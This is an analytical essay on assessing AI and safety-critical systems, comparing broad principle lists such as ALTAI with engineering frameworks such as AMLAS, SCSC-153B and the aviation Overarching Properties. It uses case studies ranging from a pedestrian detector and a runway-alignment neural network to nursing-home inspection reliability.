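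The error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the detector was a small network with about 7.5 million parameters and a current one would probably do better with distant children. Researchers have since built on the method and applied it to different technology. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites both SMIRK papers, deals with vision-language-action models, which take in images and language and control the driving. Such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector for an assessor to test. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simulated braking system much like SMIRK to try out REAL, a framework for writing requirements. It varies the pedestrian's attributes, distance and direction, as well as the surroundings, to look for conditions in which the system no longer meets its safety requirements.

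### Gaps in the principles or in the measures

SMIRK is a single case, whereas Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers. About 90% of those measures fall under four principles: fairness (46%), transparency (21%), privacy (14%) and trust (11%).

The reviewers also found that 57% of the measures apply to the model, 43% to its output, 25% to people's interaction with the output, and 16% to the data. These shares add up to more than 100% because some measures apply to several parts of the system. Very few measures apply to the whole system, and most of those that do are about energy use or emissions.

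Rismani and colleagues use the chain from attribute to harm, described earlier, to judge how much a measure reveals about harm. For SMIRK, with the component and the measure added, it might run as follows:

1. **Component:** the pedestrian detector.
2. **Attribute:** how reliably it notices people.
3. **Measure:** the share of images within 50 metres in which it misses someone.
4. **Hazard:** it misses people more often than the limit allows, so the car may not brake.
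5. **Harm:** the car injures a pedestrian.

A number near the top of this chain can be a poor guide to what happens further down. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK still made 533 false detections across all distances, but 507 of them were of children more than 80 metres away. In those cases, SMIRK had detected a real child but drawn the box too inaccurately for the test to count it as correct. Braking for a child on a collision course would have been right, so these detections were not ghost braking.

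Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measure of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 213 of the measures, or 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The papers rarely discussed thresholds, and none explained how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few on environmental harm tracked energy use over time. A hospital using a fairness measure from this literature would often have to decide for itself which results indicate a problem.

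*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines the link between performance measures and hazards in an emergency braking system for aircraft, in which a neural network detects certain signs in video from a forward-facing camera. The system uses a fixed number of consecutive results to confirm or reject a sign, and it alerts the crew or brakes only after confirming one. Safety therefore depends on the error rate after confirmation, which can be very different from the model's error rate on a single image.

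A principle can cover a problem that nobody has published a good way to measure, so these gaps in the measures are not necessarily gaps in the principles. The principles have a gap only if nothing on the list would lead a careful assessor to the problem. Non-maleficence plainly includes physical safety, though the reviewers filed few measures under it. Over-reliance has both a question in ALTAI and published measures, such as how often people accept an AI's suggestions. Dignity is a principle with hardly any measures.

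The review's scope further limits what it can show about safety-critical settings. It considered only measures for "non-embodied" AI systems, which excludes cars and robots, so the SMIRK tests would not have qualified. It also searched mainly computing databases for measures of adherence to ethical principles, and safety engineers who measure collisions or equipment failures may never describe their work in those terms. This search may partly explain why the review found so few safety measures.

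The shortage still matters, because an assessor with a list and little time will probably use whatever measures are available, and end up with plenty of numbers about the model's fairness and few about what happens when a tired nurse uses it. Switching to a framework would not solve this, because a team using PRAISE to argue that a system respects patients' autonomy would need evidence from the same thin literature. The advantage of a framework is that the team would have to admit the evidence was missing.

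### What an engineering framework leaves out

The SMIRK safety case contained little about privacy or society. Comparing an engineering framework with ALTAI question by question can help show whether this is typical. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, includes such a comparison (SCSC, 2022). The document sets objectives at three levels: the computation, such as an image classifier; the architecture around it, which should tolerate its faults; and the whole platform, such as a car. Developers must provide evidence that they have met each objective, but can choose how to structure their argument.

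An appendix takes 68 questions from ALTAI and lists the objectives relevant to each. It has none for 21 of them.

| ALTAI requirement | Questions | Questions with no objective | Example with no objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 10 | 0 | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | 2 | Telling users how long security updates will continue |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | 4 | Training the system on personal data |
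| Transparency | 5 | 0 | None |
| Fairness | 10 | 4 | Involving a wide range of people in the design |
| Society and environment | 8 | 6 | Loss of skills among workers |
| Accountability | 8 | 5 | Redress for people the system harms |
| **Total** | **68** | **21** | |

The total overstates how close the matches are. SCSC acknowledges in its notes that six more questions have objectives with a somewhat different purpose. For example, it matches a question about the right to privacy with an objective that is mainly about security. Both environmental questions have a match only if "safe" includes avoiding environmental harm.

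SCSC concludes that the comparison revealed no significant shortcomings in its document. This is fair given the document's intended scope, since SCSC deliberately leaves most of the missing topics to lawyers, managers or general engineering standards. But a hospital that used only SCSC-153B to assess an AI scan reader would not be prompted to ask whether it will leave junior radiologists without enough practice. This could eventually become a safety problem too, if the radiologists then fail to notice the scan reader's mistakes.

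The largest gap is in the requirement on society and the environment, which Borg and colleagues also set aside when they used ALTAI. Engineers seem inclined to omit these topics whichever approach they use, but a list makes the omission visible because someone has to write "not applicable" next to the question.

ALTAI also has gaps. Six of SCSC's 19 objectives for the computation are not matched to any ALTAI question, including finding the limits within which an algorithm performs well and protecting against typical errors such as overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. The objectives on a platform's operating environment and its effects on the things it interacts with are also unmatched, which fits the argument that lists tend to miss interactions. These gaps are weaker evidence than the 21 unmatched questions, though, because SCSC was checking its own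 document against ALTAI and had no reason to record every link.

ALTAI is sometimes more specific than SCSC-153B. It includes questions about stop buttons and hiring people to attack the system, while SCSC-153B has broad objectives on safe behaviour and foreseeable misuse. An inexperienced team could well think of a stop button sooner with ALTAI's list.

These omissions come from the scope chosen for each framework, not from having a structure. SCSC chose to leave out ethics, whereas PRAISE puts it at the top of the argument, and the STPA analysis of the sepsis alarm covered patients' privacy. Most engineering frameworks have been scoped to physical safety.

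### A trial that would settle the matter

The evidence so far suggests that a broad list leads assessors to more kinds of problem, while a framework helps them find more individual failures within its scope. But the SMIRK studies used different versions and overlapping teams, and SCSC compared documents rather than assessors. Settling the question would require the experiment outlined earlier, in which separate teams look for known problems in the same system.

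Researchers already compare methods on the same system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) applies DeepSTPA, a version of STPA for systems that learn, to automatic emergency braking and compares the results with a baseline. This study design would also work with a list of principles as one of the methods, as long as several independent teams used each method.

Experimenters could randomly assign experienced assessors to four groups. The first would use a list such as ALTAI, the second would use STPA and AMLAS, and the third would use all three. The fourth would rely on their own expertise, because a good engineer may find most of the problems without a formal method. All the assessors would receive the same documents, test data and access to the system.

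SMIRK would be a good system in which to plant the problems, because anyone can inspect its code, data and safety case, although the experimenters would have to change it enough that teams could not simply look up the known errors. The choice of problems could easily decide the winner. If they planted mostly privacy violations, the list would do well, and if they planted mostly timing faults, the framework would. They should therefore report the results separately for at least four types:

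- faults in a component, such as a detector that misses road workers
- dangerous interactions, such as a handover that gives the driver too little time
- problems in the organisation, such as a supplier that updates the model without telling the carmaker
- ethical problems, such as data collection without consent

Two teams would not be enough, because one might just be better than the other. Suppose there are 20 planted problems, and the number that teams find with the same method has a standard deviation of 3. The experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 problems between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of teams they need for each method is then about

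2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² ÷ 3² ≈ 16

The four groups total 64 teams. Detecting a difference of only 1.5 problems would require four times as many.

Judges who do not know which method a team used should decide whether each finding is real and how serious it is. They should also count false alarms, since a team could otherwise score well by listing every danger it could imagine. Planted problems include only what the experimenters thought of, so a second part of the trial could use a system that later had a real accident and give the teams only the documents that existed before the accident.

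The experimenters would also have to decide how much time to allow. If the framework teams take three weeks and the list teams take two days, the framework teams may score higher only because they looked for longer. It would be fairest to run the trial twice, once with equal hours and once with the time each method normally takes. If the framework teams scored higher only in the second version, an organisation might do just as well by giving its assessors the list and three weeks to use it.

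## Whether a shorter list means less work

An assessor can read a short list quickly but still has to find evidence for every item. The broader the items, the more the assessor also has to decide what counts as evidence. Aircraft approval shows how much work this adds, because engineers there have both a long standard and a very short alternative.

The DO-178C standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. The alternative, the Overarching Properties, lists three properties that equipment should have before an aviation authority approves it. If a shorter list means less work, the Overarching Properties should be much easier to use than DO-178C.

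### Three sentences for approving aircraft equipment

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, gives the exact wording:

- **Intent:** "The defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior." In practice, the written requirements must capture everything that the stakeholders need, including what regulations and the safety assessment call for.
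- **Correctness:** "The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" (that is, the written requirements), "under foreseeable operating conditions." The product must meet those requirements in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- **Innocuity:** "Any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" (in other words, anything extra) "has no unacceptable impact." An unused function in a bought-in component, for example, must not make the aircraft less safe.

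The Warsaw crash shows why Intent and Correctness are separate. The software met its detailed requirements, but those requirements did not capture what the designers wanted.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the work with a workshop in December 2015 and presented the properties to the public in September 2016. Opinions there ranged, in Holloway's words, from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". A working group then spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria to judge whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the criteria, so the group published the properties alone in 2019. Simple criteria might have kept the workload down, but the group could not produce them. It turned instead to a method in which the company writes an explicit argument and the authority assesses it.

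Holloway uses a thought experiment to explain why three properties might be enough. Suppose an oracle called Quinn is never wrong. If Quinn confirmed that a product had all three properties, and that having them was sufficient, the authority could approve the product without knowing how it was built. Real authorities have no such oracle, so they need grounds for believing both that the three properties are sufficient and that the product has them.

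Holloway acknowledges that sufficiency is an assumption. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties and still does not deserve approval, and by 2019 nobody had done so. But the challenge is hard to meet, because the definitions are so broad that almost any flaw would violate one of the properties. The full text also assumes, without requiring proof, that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. Existing standards have no abstract proof of sufficiency either, but they have a long record of safe aircraft.

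Most of the work is in showing that a product has the properties. The full text fits on one page, but it adds eight definitions, six things that must exist (such as a record of the safety assessment), two assumptions and eight constraints on how to demonstrate the properties. One constraint applies when developers break requirements down in stages. If there are three intermediate stages between the top-level requirements and the finished product, they might make four demonstrations, each showing that one stage is correct with respect to the one above. They must then explain why the four together are enough.

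### What the short wording leaves to the applicant

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway respond to five misconceptions about the properties. Several of their replies also help explain where the work comes from.

Daw and Holloway say the properties are a new way to express principles that aviation has long accepted, in reply to people who think they introduce fundamentally new concepts. An experienced engineer should therefore find the properties easier to learn, but still has to do most of the familiar work, such as gathering requirements, testing and assessing hazards.

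Others confuse the properties with qualities of a system, such as robustness or reliability. Daw and Holloway show the difference using generalisation, meaning how well a model copes with inputs it has never seen. Intent covers the required level of performance, Correctness covers the tests that demonstrate it, and Innocuity covers what keeps the system safe beyond the tested range. A quality that might be one line on a list of principles therefore needs work under all three properties.

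The Overarching Properties are not compatible with a checklist, and the belief that they are is the misconception that matters most for workload. Under an established standard, experts have already agreed on the objectives, so the company and the authority negotiate only about how to meet them. With the Overarching Properties, the company must also propose and justify the objectives for its product, which is partly why the properties are so short.

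Daw and Holloway also correct two other misconceptions, arguing that the properties apply beyond aviation and are concrete enough to be practical. They point out that only four parts of the full text refer specifically to aviation, and they find similar ideas in standards for cars, railways and medical devices. To show that the properties are practical, they list 14 case studies: six on conventional systems, three on tools that engineers use to write software, and five on AI. They conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully.

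"Successfully" overstates the result of at least one of these. In a study of a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery, researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. Finding this gap was useful, but a company would still have had to finish demonstrating two of the three properties to get approval. Daw and Holloway also suggest that the properties can reduce the cost of approving software tools, but they don't estimate the savings in hours or money.

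A company can try the properties without giving up DO-178C. Holloway suggests that it could comply with DO-178C and present this as its process for ensuring that the product has all three properties. That would be an easy way to start, but the company would have to write an argument as well as meet 71 objectives.

### From three properties to about fifty statements

An industrial case study shows that the argument grows quickly. In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues applied the properties to one component of a drone, a simplified model of how the drone moves. The drone's controller uses the model's estimates to steer away from obstacles.

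Standards such as DO-178C suit this component poorly. They require engineers to break the requirements down in detail and test each one thoroughly, but the model's intermediate calculations do not matter as long as its final estimates are accurate enough. The team therefore proposed using the Overarching Properties for this component and existing standards for the rest of the drone.

Their argument compares the simplified model with a larger one that is too slow to run on board but that stakeholders already trust. The top level of the argument has 14 premises:

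| Property | Premises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 5 | The larger model is highly accurate; the requirements cover all limits on memory and timing |
| Correctness | 3 | The component is accurate enough for the controller; it copes with abnormal inputs |
| Innocuity | 6 | The safety assessment covers every unresolved problem; none of these problems has an unacceptable impact |

Many of these premises need further support. To show that the component is accurate enough, for instance, engineers must identify tests that cover the drone's whole range of operation and collect the results. They must then find every estimate that falls outside a cautious margin and show that none of these makes the controller unsafe. The complete diagram has nearly 50 statements below the three properties, and the team describes the project as a small sample of a much larger system.

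This list of premises is closer in length to DO-178C's list of objectives than to three sentences. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one objective may require thousands of tests while one premise may need only a short calculation. The drone team may still have saved work overall, because it avoided writing and testing detailed requirements that would have added little to safety. A company with conventional software would gain less, since DO-178C already supplies an argument that experts accept.

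### A neural network that lines up an aircraft

The properties should be most useful for technologies like neural networks, which existing standards do not fit well. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. "DAL A" is the highest level of criticality, for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic. The nine researchers, from GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, assumed this level to give their approach a hard test. Several of them had also worked on the battery monitor, whose failure would have had only minor consequences. The FAA sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy.

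The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera sends images to its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images too unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and determines a correction, which the autopilot carries out. A human can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

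The researchers used an existing network and public data from Stanford University. The images, 179,327 for training and 26,396 for testing, came from a flight simulator, with one type of small aircraft on a single runway. The network's creators kept it small so that they could analyse it mathematically. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained separate networks for four conditions and a fifth on all the images. The table shows each network's error on test images, with the two estimates combined in a single score, where lower is better.

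| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on everything is the obvious choice, and it does better at night than the network trained only on night images. But its error at night is still four to six times its error in the other conditions. The table doesn't show whether this is dangerous, because the score combines distance with angle and the researchers set no limit for either. All the images come from a camera on the right wing, so the nose and left-wing cameras would need their own data.

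### Six ways to fail and four requirements

Before writing the argument, Paul and colleagues carried out a hazard assessment. For each function, analysts consider what would happen if it stopped working or gave wrong results without anyone noticing. They do this for every phase of flight, from the gate to landing, then rate the severity and justify the rating. Paul and colleagues described six failure conditions and rated them all catastrophic.

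| Level | Function lost | Function wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering | Incorrect steering |
| The three cameras and perception subsystems | No usable estimates from any of the three | Dangerously misleading estimates from the combined set |
| Neural network | No estimate, because the filter rejects unfamiliar images | Wrong estimate, because of common distortions missing from the training data |

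The filter can cause a failure by working as intended. This resembles the problem with SMIRK, whose anomaly detector rejected images of real pedestrians. The researchers say these six are representative and that there are others they have not specified.

They then wrote four requirements:

1. The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centre line during approach and landing.
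2. The network must compute this angle when it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data must include every known kind of variation in the input, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions.
4. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The third requirement deals with distorted images. The fourth exists because any network may get an ordinary image wrong if it is unlike those the network was trained on, and the subsystem cannot detect the error. Comparing three cameras may let the flight management system detect it.

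These requirements are not enough for a real aircraft. None covers the distance from the centre line, which the network is supposed to estimate, and none limits the error in the angle. An airline could reasonably object that they do not capture what it needs, in which case the system lacks Intent. The fourth requirement would also not trigger if all three networks made the same mistake, which is plausible at night if their training data is similar. In the version that nobody can override, an announcement would not correct the aircraft's steering.

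Paul and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They describe the third requirement as notional, leave its quality outside the scope of their work, and say they chose three cameras as a simple illustration. But a company seeking approval would have to fill these gaps, and every extra requirement would need evidence.

### What each property requires of the runway system

For **Intent**, engineers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. They must also show that nobody will use the network outside the conditions stakeholders intend, and that the development data suit those conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. Intent covers the data because a network learns its detailed behaviour from them, so they partly replace the detailed requirements used for ordinary software.

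For **Correctness**, engineers must show that they trained the network properly and that it meets its requirements. They test it once after training and again on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute, using data kept separate from the development data. They must also make sure the software prepares images the same way during development, testing and flight, since a small change in cropping or brightness could make the test results irrelevant.

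Innocuity is the most difficult. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace parts of the code to the requirements and look for code that serves none of them. This is often impossible with a neural network, because nobody can say which neurons serve which requirement. The researchers therefore ask engineers to identify every failure condition of the component, then mitigate each one through a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. They count an ordinary wrong answer as a failure condition if it could contribute to a higher-level failure, even though everyone expects a network to make some mistakes. If engineers have found and dealt with every harmful behaviour, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, even if nobody knows which requirement that part serves.

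The reasoning is sound, but it depends on having found every failure condition. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that this is hard to prove mathematically for systems that operate in the real world. Their own example leaves some failure conditions unspecified, so they could not yet use this argument to show that the runway system has Innocuity.

The three arguments are also only templates. The researchers do not provide the evidence for a finished argument or prescribe how to obtain it. For each product, engineers would have to adapt the premises, break many of them into smaller ones and write a plan as detailed as those they write for existing standards. Other teams would have to verify the cameras' image processing and the flight management system separately. The report ends with several questions that nobody has fully answered:

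- How can engineers define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter?
- How can they put a number on the probability that a network will fail?
- How can they test efficiently whether the data represent complex operating conditions?
- How can the system reliably detect a network's failures while it is operating?
- Can the arguments make use of explanations of how a model works?

Some of these would prevent approval. If engineers cannot show that their data are representative, they face the same problem with Intent and Correctness as the battery monitor team. DO-178C would not solve these problems either, so the technology itself creates much of the work. The three properties make the unanswered questions easier to see, but a company still has to answer them before its aircraft can carry passengers.

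### Early testing of a third-party framework

Structured frameworks often have little evidence of being easy to use. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offer not even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. They set out to do better with a framework for outside experts, which has four components:

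- a matrix that shows how far each group, from leaders to the people affected, is responsible for each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each group
- a "maturity matrix" that describes four levels of practice, from lagging to industry-leading, for both the process and the results at each stage
- a template for the final report, with an overall grade and recommendations

The third component saves assessors some of the work that the Overarching Properties leave to them. For example, the matrix describes good and bad practice for fitting an AI system into an organisation's existing work, so the assessor does not have to invent a standard.

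Two members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already abandoned. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Neither is safety-critical in the way flight control or surgery is, although a bad housing decision can do serious harm.

The researchers interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool, for one to two hours each. That is four to eight hours of interviews for the first tool and seven to 14 for the second, not counting preparation, grading and writing the report. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, although the framework calls for them, so a full assessment would take longer, perhaps much longer.

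They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who had seen a ten-minute presentation of the framework but had not used it. Most expected it to be easy to use. One foresaw "no issues" for experienced professionals, and another thought they could "easily learn" all its parts. Several found it familiar because it resembled the internal procedures of well-run organisations. But one expert repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some also warned that assessors could make errors, which might be severe if the system was risky.

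The people who had to answer the questions were less comfortable. One user of the housing tool found the framework far from their usual way of thinking and doubted whether their answers had helped. They also thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. An approach that is simple for a professional assessor can still be hard for the nurses, drivers or patients whose knowledge the assessment needs.

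Participants also worried about time and money. They suggested reserving the framework for high-risk uses, asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. Kim and colleagues suggest starting the assessment early. The document tool never went into use, partly because its developers had not consulted the intended users enough at the beginning. An assessment at that point might have taken a few hours of interviews and saved the cost of building the tool.

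### Learning, applying and reviewing

"Simple" can describe three different kinds of effort, and the approaches distribute them differently.

| Approach | Learning it | Applying it | Reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | A long standard, but one that many aviation engineers already know | Meet objectives that experts have already agreed | Check that the activities and documents meet the objectives |
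| Overarching Properties | One page, plus training in how to write and judge arguments | Propose objectives, write an argument and gather evidence for each product | Judge the argument as well as the evidence |
| Third-party framework | Probably easy for professionals, harder for some of the people they interview | Conduct interviews, collect documents and grade each stage | Read a graded report with recommendations |

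The three sentences are quick to learn, but learning to argue from them takes longer. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is the fifth document in a series. To understand it fully, a reader needs the previous four, which cover the properties, the nature of arguments, a notation for writing them and a method for assessing them. Wasson and Holloway also list training and workforce development as remaining challenges. In the drone study, an expert in argumentation and an experienced certification specialist wrote most of the argument together, and Daw and colleagues expect teams to need both kinds of expertise while the method is new. They found that engineers used to listing activities ("test the software") have to learn to write statements that can be true or false ("the software responds in time").

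Applying the properties takes more work when the technology is unfamiliar, because the company has no accepted argument to start from. Compared with DO-178C, the properties may add the most work at the review stage. Daw and colleagues propose that the authority review the planned argument and raise objections until both sides agree, then do the same with the finished one. Reviewers have to check that the argument is well formed and valid, and checking validity requires technical knowledge of the product. These reviews could overwhelm the authority if every company submits an argument of its own design.

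Daw and colleagues suggest a library of approved argument patterns as a remedy. This would save companies and reviewers effort, but each pattern would also settle in advance some questions that the three properties leave open. With enough patterns, engineers would again have something much like a detailed standard, though it might suit neural networks better than DO-178C does.

There is no good evidence about which approach costs less in total. The drone and runway studies do not report the hours spent, the cost of the work or how long a reviewer would need. Kim and colleagues give the length of their interviews but leave the costs and burdens of assurance to future research. None of these studies applies two approaches to the same product and compares the costs.

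A company could fill this gap by choosing a component that already has approval under DO-178C and asking a separate team to write an Overarching Properties argument for it. Both teams would need to log their hours by task, and the authority would need to log its own, including time spent on objections and revisions. The results should keep training separate, since a company pays most of that cost once. If training takes L hours, and each of n products then takes A hours to assess and R hours to review, the average per product is

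L ÷ n + A + R

If training takes 400 hours, it adds 400 hours of work per product for a company with one product, but 40 for a company with ten. A start-up with one product and a large manufacturer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same approach, even if both measured the work correctly.

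## Whether two assessors reach the same judgement

If two competent assessors examine the same AI scan reader and reach opposite verdicts, the hospital learns more about the assessors than about the scan reader. Researchers who compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States found more agreement where the requirements were broad. This is surprising because precise requirements seem easier to agree on. People can argue at length about whether a system is "robust", but hardly about whether its developers kept a test log. Certainty is also the main advantage of rules in the trade-off that Schuett and colleagues describe.

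### Nursing homes in two countries

Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987, after a series of scandals. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit that they agreed at first and thought nobody could rate such standards reliably. American inspectors, by contrast, had over 500 federal standards by 1986, and state rules brought the total to more than a thousand for most of them.

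The researchers tested the Australian standards on a sample of 50 homes, only one of which refused to take part. A government team of two or three inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home. An experienced nurse assessed the home alone at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing their ratings.

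The assessors agreed far more than the researchers had expected. They gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes before discussing their reasons and in 94% afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93 before discussion and 0.96 after, where 1 means perfect agreement.

For the United States, Braithwaite and Braithwaite relied on earlier studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

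| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Overlap between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month | Both cited 8% of all the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both cited 58% of all the deficiencies |

These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the American figures cover only the faults that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones also include every standard that both sides judged to be met. Suppose each Wisconsin home was checked against 500 rules, making 10,000 ratings. The teams cited 437 deficiencies and agreed on about 35, so they differed on about 400 ratings and matched on the other 96%.

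Australia still seems to show higher agreement on the American measure. The homes in the study failed an average of 13 of the 31 standards. If the two sides agreed on 88% of all ratings, they differed on about four standards per home, and both found roughly 75% of the failures that either found. The fairest comparison is with New York and Massachusetts, where the teams also visited together and the figure was 58%. The difference between 75% and 58% is real, but much smaller than the difference between 88% and 8%.

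### Agreement beyond chance

Two assessors can also agree often by luck. Suppose each of them checks 100 requirements, passes 90 and fails 10, but picks the failures at random. They will both pass about 81 requirements (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail about one, so they will agree on 82 without having looked at anything. If two real assessors with the same pass rate agree on 88, they have gained only 6 of the 18 points that chance left available. A statistic called kappa expresses this:

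kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. If the two assessors had each passed only half the requirements, the agreement expected by chance would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that luck did not explain their results. Fewer than half of the ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about as readily on failures as on passes.

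### Why more rules can bring less agreement

Their explanation, the reliability paradox, is that making each requirement more precise can make the whole inspection less consistent. Nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors tended to cite the familiar ones, and at the end the team leader ticked "met" for the rest without reading them. One team thought a home's food problems were too serious to check in the time available, so it passed the home on every dietary standard and left the problems for a dietician two weeks later.

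Inspectors could also choose from many rules when citing the same fault. Two teams could see the same patient wrongly tied to a chair and cite different rules, or one team could cite one rule and the other three. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that some of the disagreement is only this kind of misclassification, but it still changes the home's record.

Fixed procedures made matters worse. In New York, inspectors were supposed to check only the patient's records to judge whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector also watched staff give care and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this extra check as a departure from procedure. Managers also learned the procedures, so if inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

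The Australian inspectors focused on how residents fared. Two teams can agree on whether a particular home's residents like their food, even if they may never agree on what counts as nice food. The Australians could also follow up whatever looked wrong, whereas American inspectors had to select residents at random until 1990. Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched four nurses argue for 37 minutes about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample.

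Evidence from within the United States supports part of this account. In Wisconsin, researchers gave two-person teams just 11 criteria for the quality of care, and the teams reached a reliability of 0.78. Their scores were almost unrelated to the number of faults official inspectors had cited. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite say their hypothesis "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and flawed. They also suspect that inspectors from different Australian states would disagree more than inspectors from the same state.

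### How far the comparison applies to AI

None of this research concerned AI. Nursing-home inspectors can walk around and talk to residents, and most of them trained as nurses. An AI assessment, by contrast, may involve a lawyer, a software engineer and a doctor who use the word "safe" differently.

The American rules also lacked the structure of a framework such as AMLAS, in which the questions build on one another, so assessors do not face a thousand separate items at once. Each Australian team had to write down the good and bad points under every standard, discuss them, and explain its ratings to the home's managers. ALTAI requires nothing like this. The Australian results are therefore better evidence for using a few broad questions with a demanding procedure for answering them than for using a short list alone.

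*Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands* (Tuijn, Robben and colleagues, 2011) compared a lightly structured inspection tool with a highly structured one. With the lightly structured tool, inspectors raised widely different topics from visit to visit, and some warning signs never came up. More structure solved this problem, but the meaning of a given judgement varied under both tools.

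### Rewriting the form or discussing cases

Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) later tested two remedies in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*. They first changed the form that Dutch nursing-home inspectors used, rewording its negative statements as positive ones and making inspectors tick the relevant risks before giving a judgement. They then randomly assigned 25 inspectors to the old or the new form and asked them to rate 16 written cases, half on bedsores and half on the professionalism of staff.

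Four weeks later, 15 of the inspectors attended a meeting. They had 30 minutes per topic to rank four cases by risk, and could move a case only if everyone agreed. Afterwards they rated 16 similar cases with the old form.

| Condition | Reliability, professionalism | Reliability, bedsores |
|---|---|---|
| Old form | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| New form | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Old form after the meeting | 0.59 | 0.54 |

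The meeting helped more than the new form, probably because many of the disagreements had little to do with wording. Some inspectors refused on principle to give the rating "no risk", and others avoided "very high risk" to stay on good terms with the home. Tuijn and colleagues calculated that adding inspectors to a visit would make judgements more reliable, but that the benefit would tail off after about three.

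The evidence for the meeting is weaker than the evidence for the form because the researchers did not randomly select who attended. Nobody had trained the inspectors to use the new form, which may explain why it had so little effect. A detailed AI framework could have similarly little effect if a hospital gives it to untrained staff.

### Seven criteria or sixty-five

There is a similar pair of approaches for judging AI developers' frontier safety policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a few broad criteria, such as credibility and robustness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on much narrower criteria, such as whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, even if only as a scenario.

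| | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 7, with 21 indicators | 65, each with a checklist |
| Scale | A to F | Seven steps from 0% to 100% |
| Who judges | Outside experts, through surveys, workshops or audits | One researcher scores, two others review |
| Results | Invented sample grades only | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Agreement between independent raters | Not measured | Not measured |

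The paper proposing the rubric says to expect inconsistent scores. A policy gets a D if it "partially" satisfies a criterion and an E if it "minimally" does so, and graders could easily differ over which word fits. One remedy the paper suggests, similar to the Dutch meeting, is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades.

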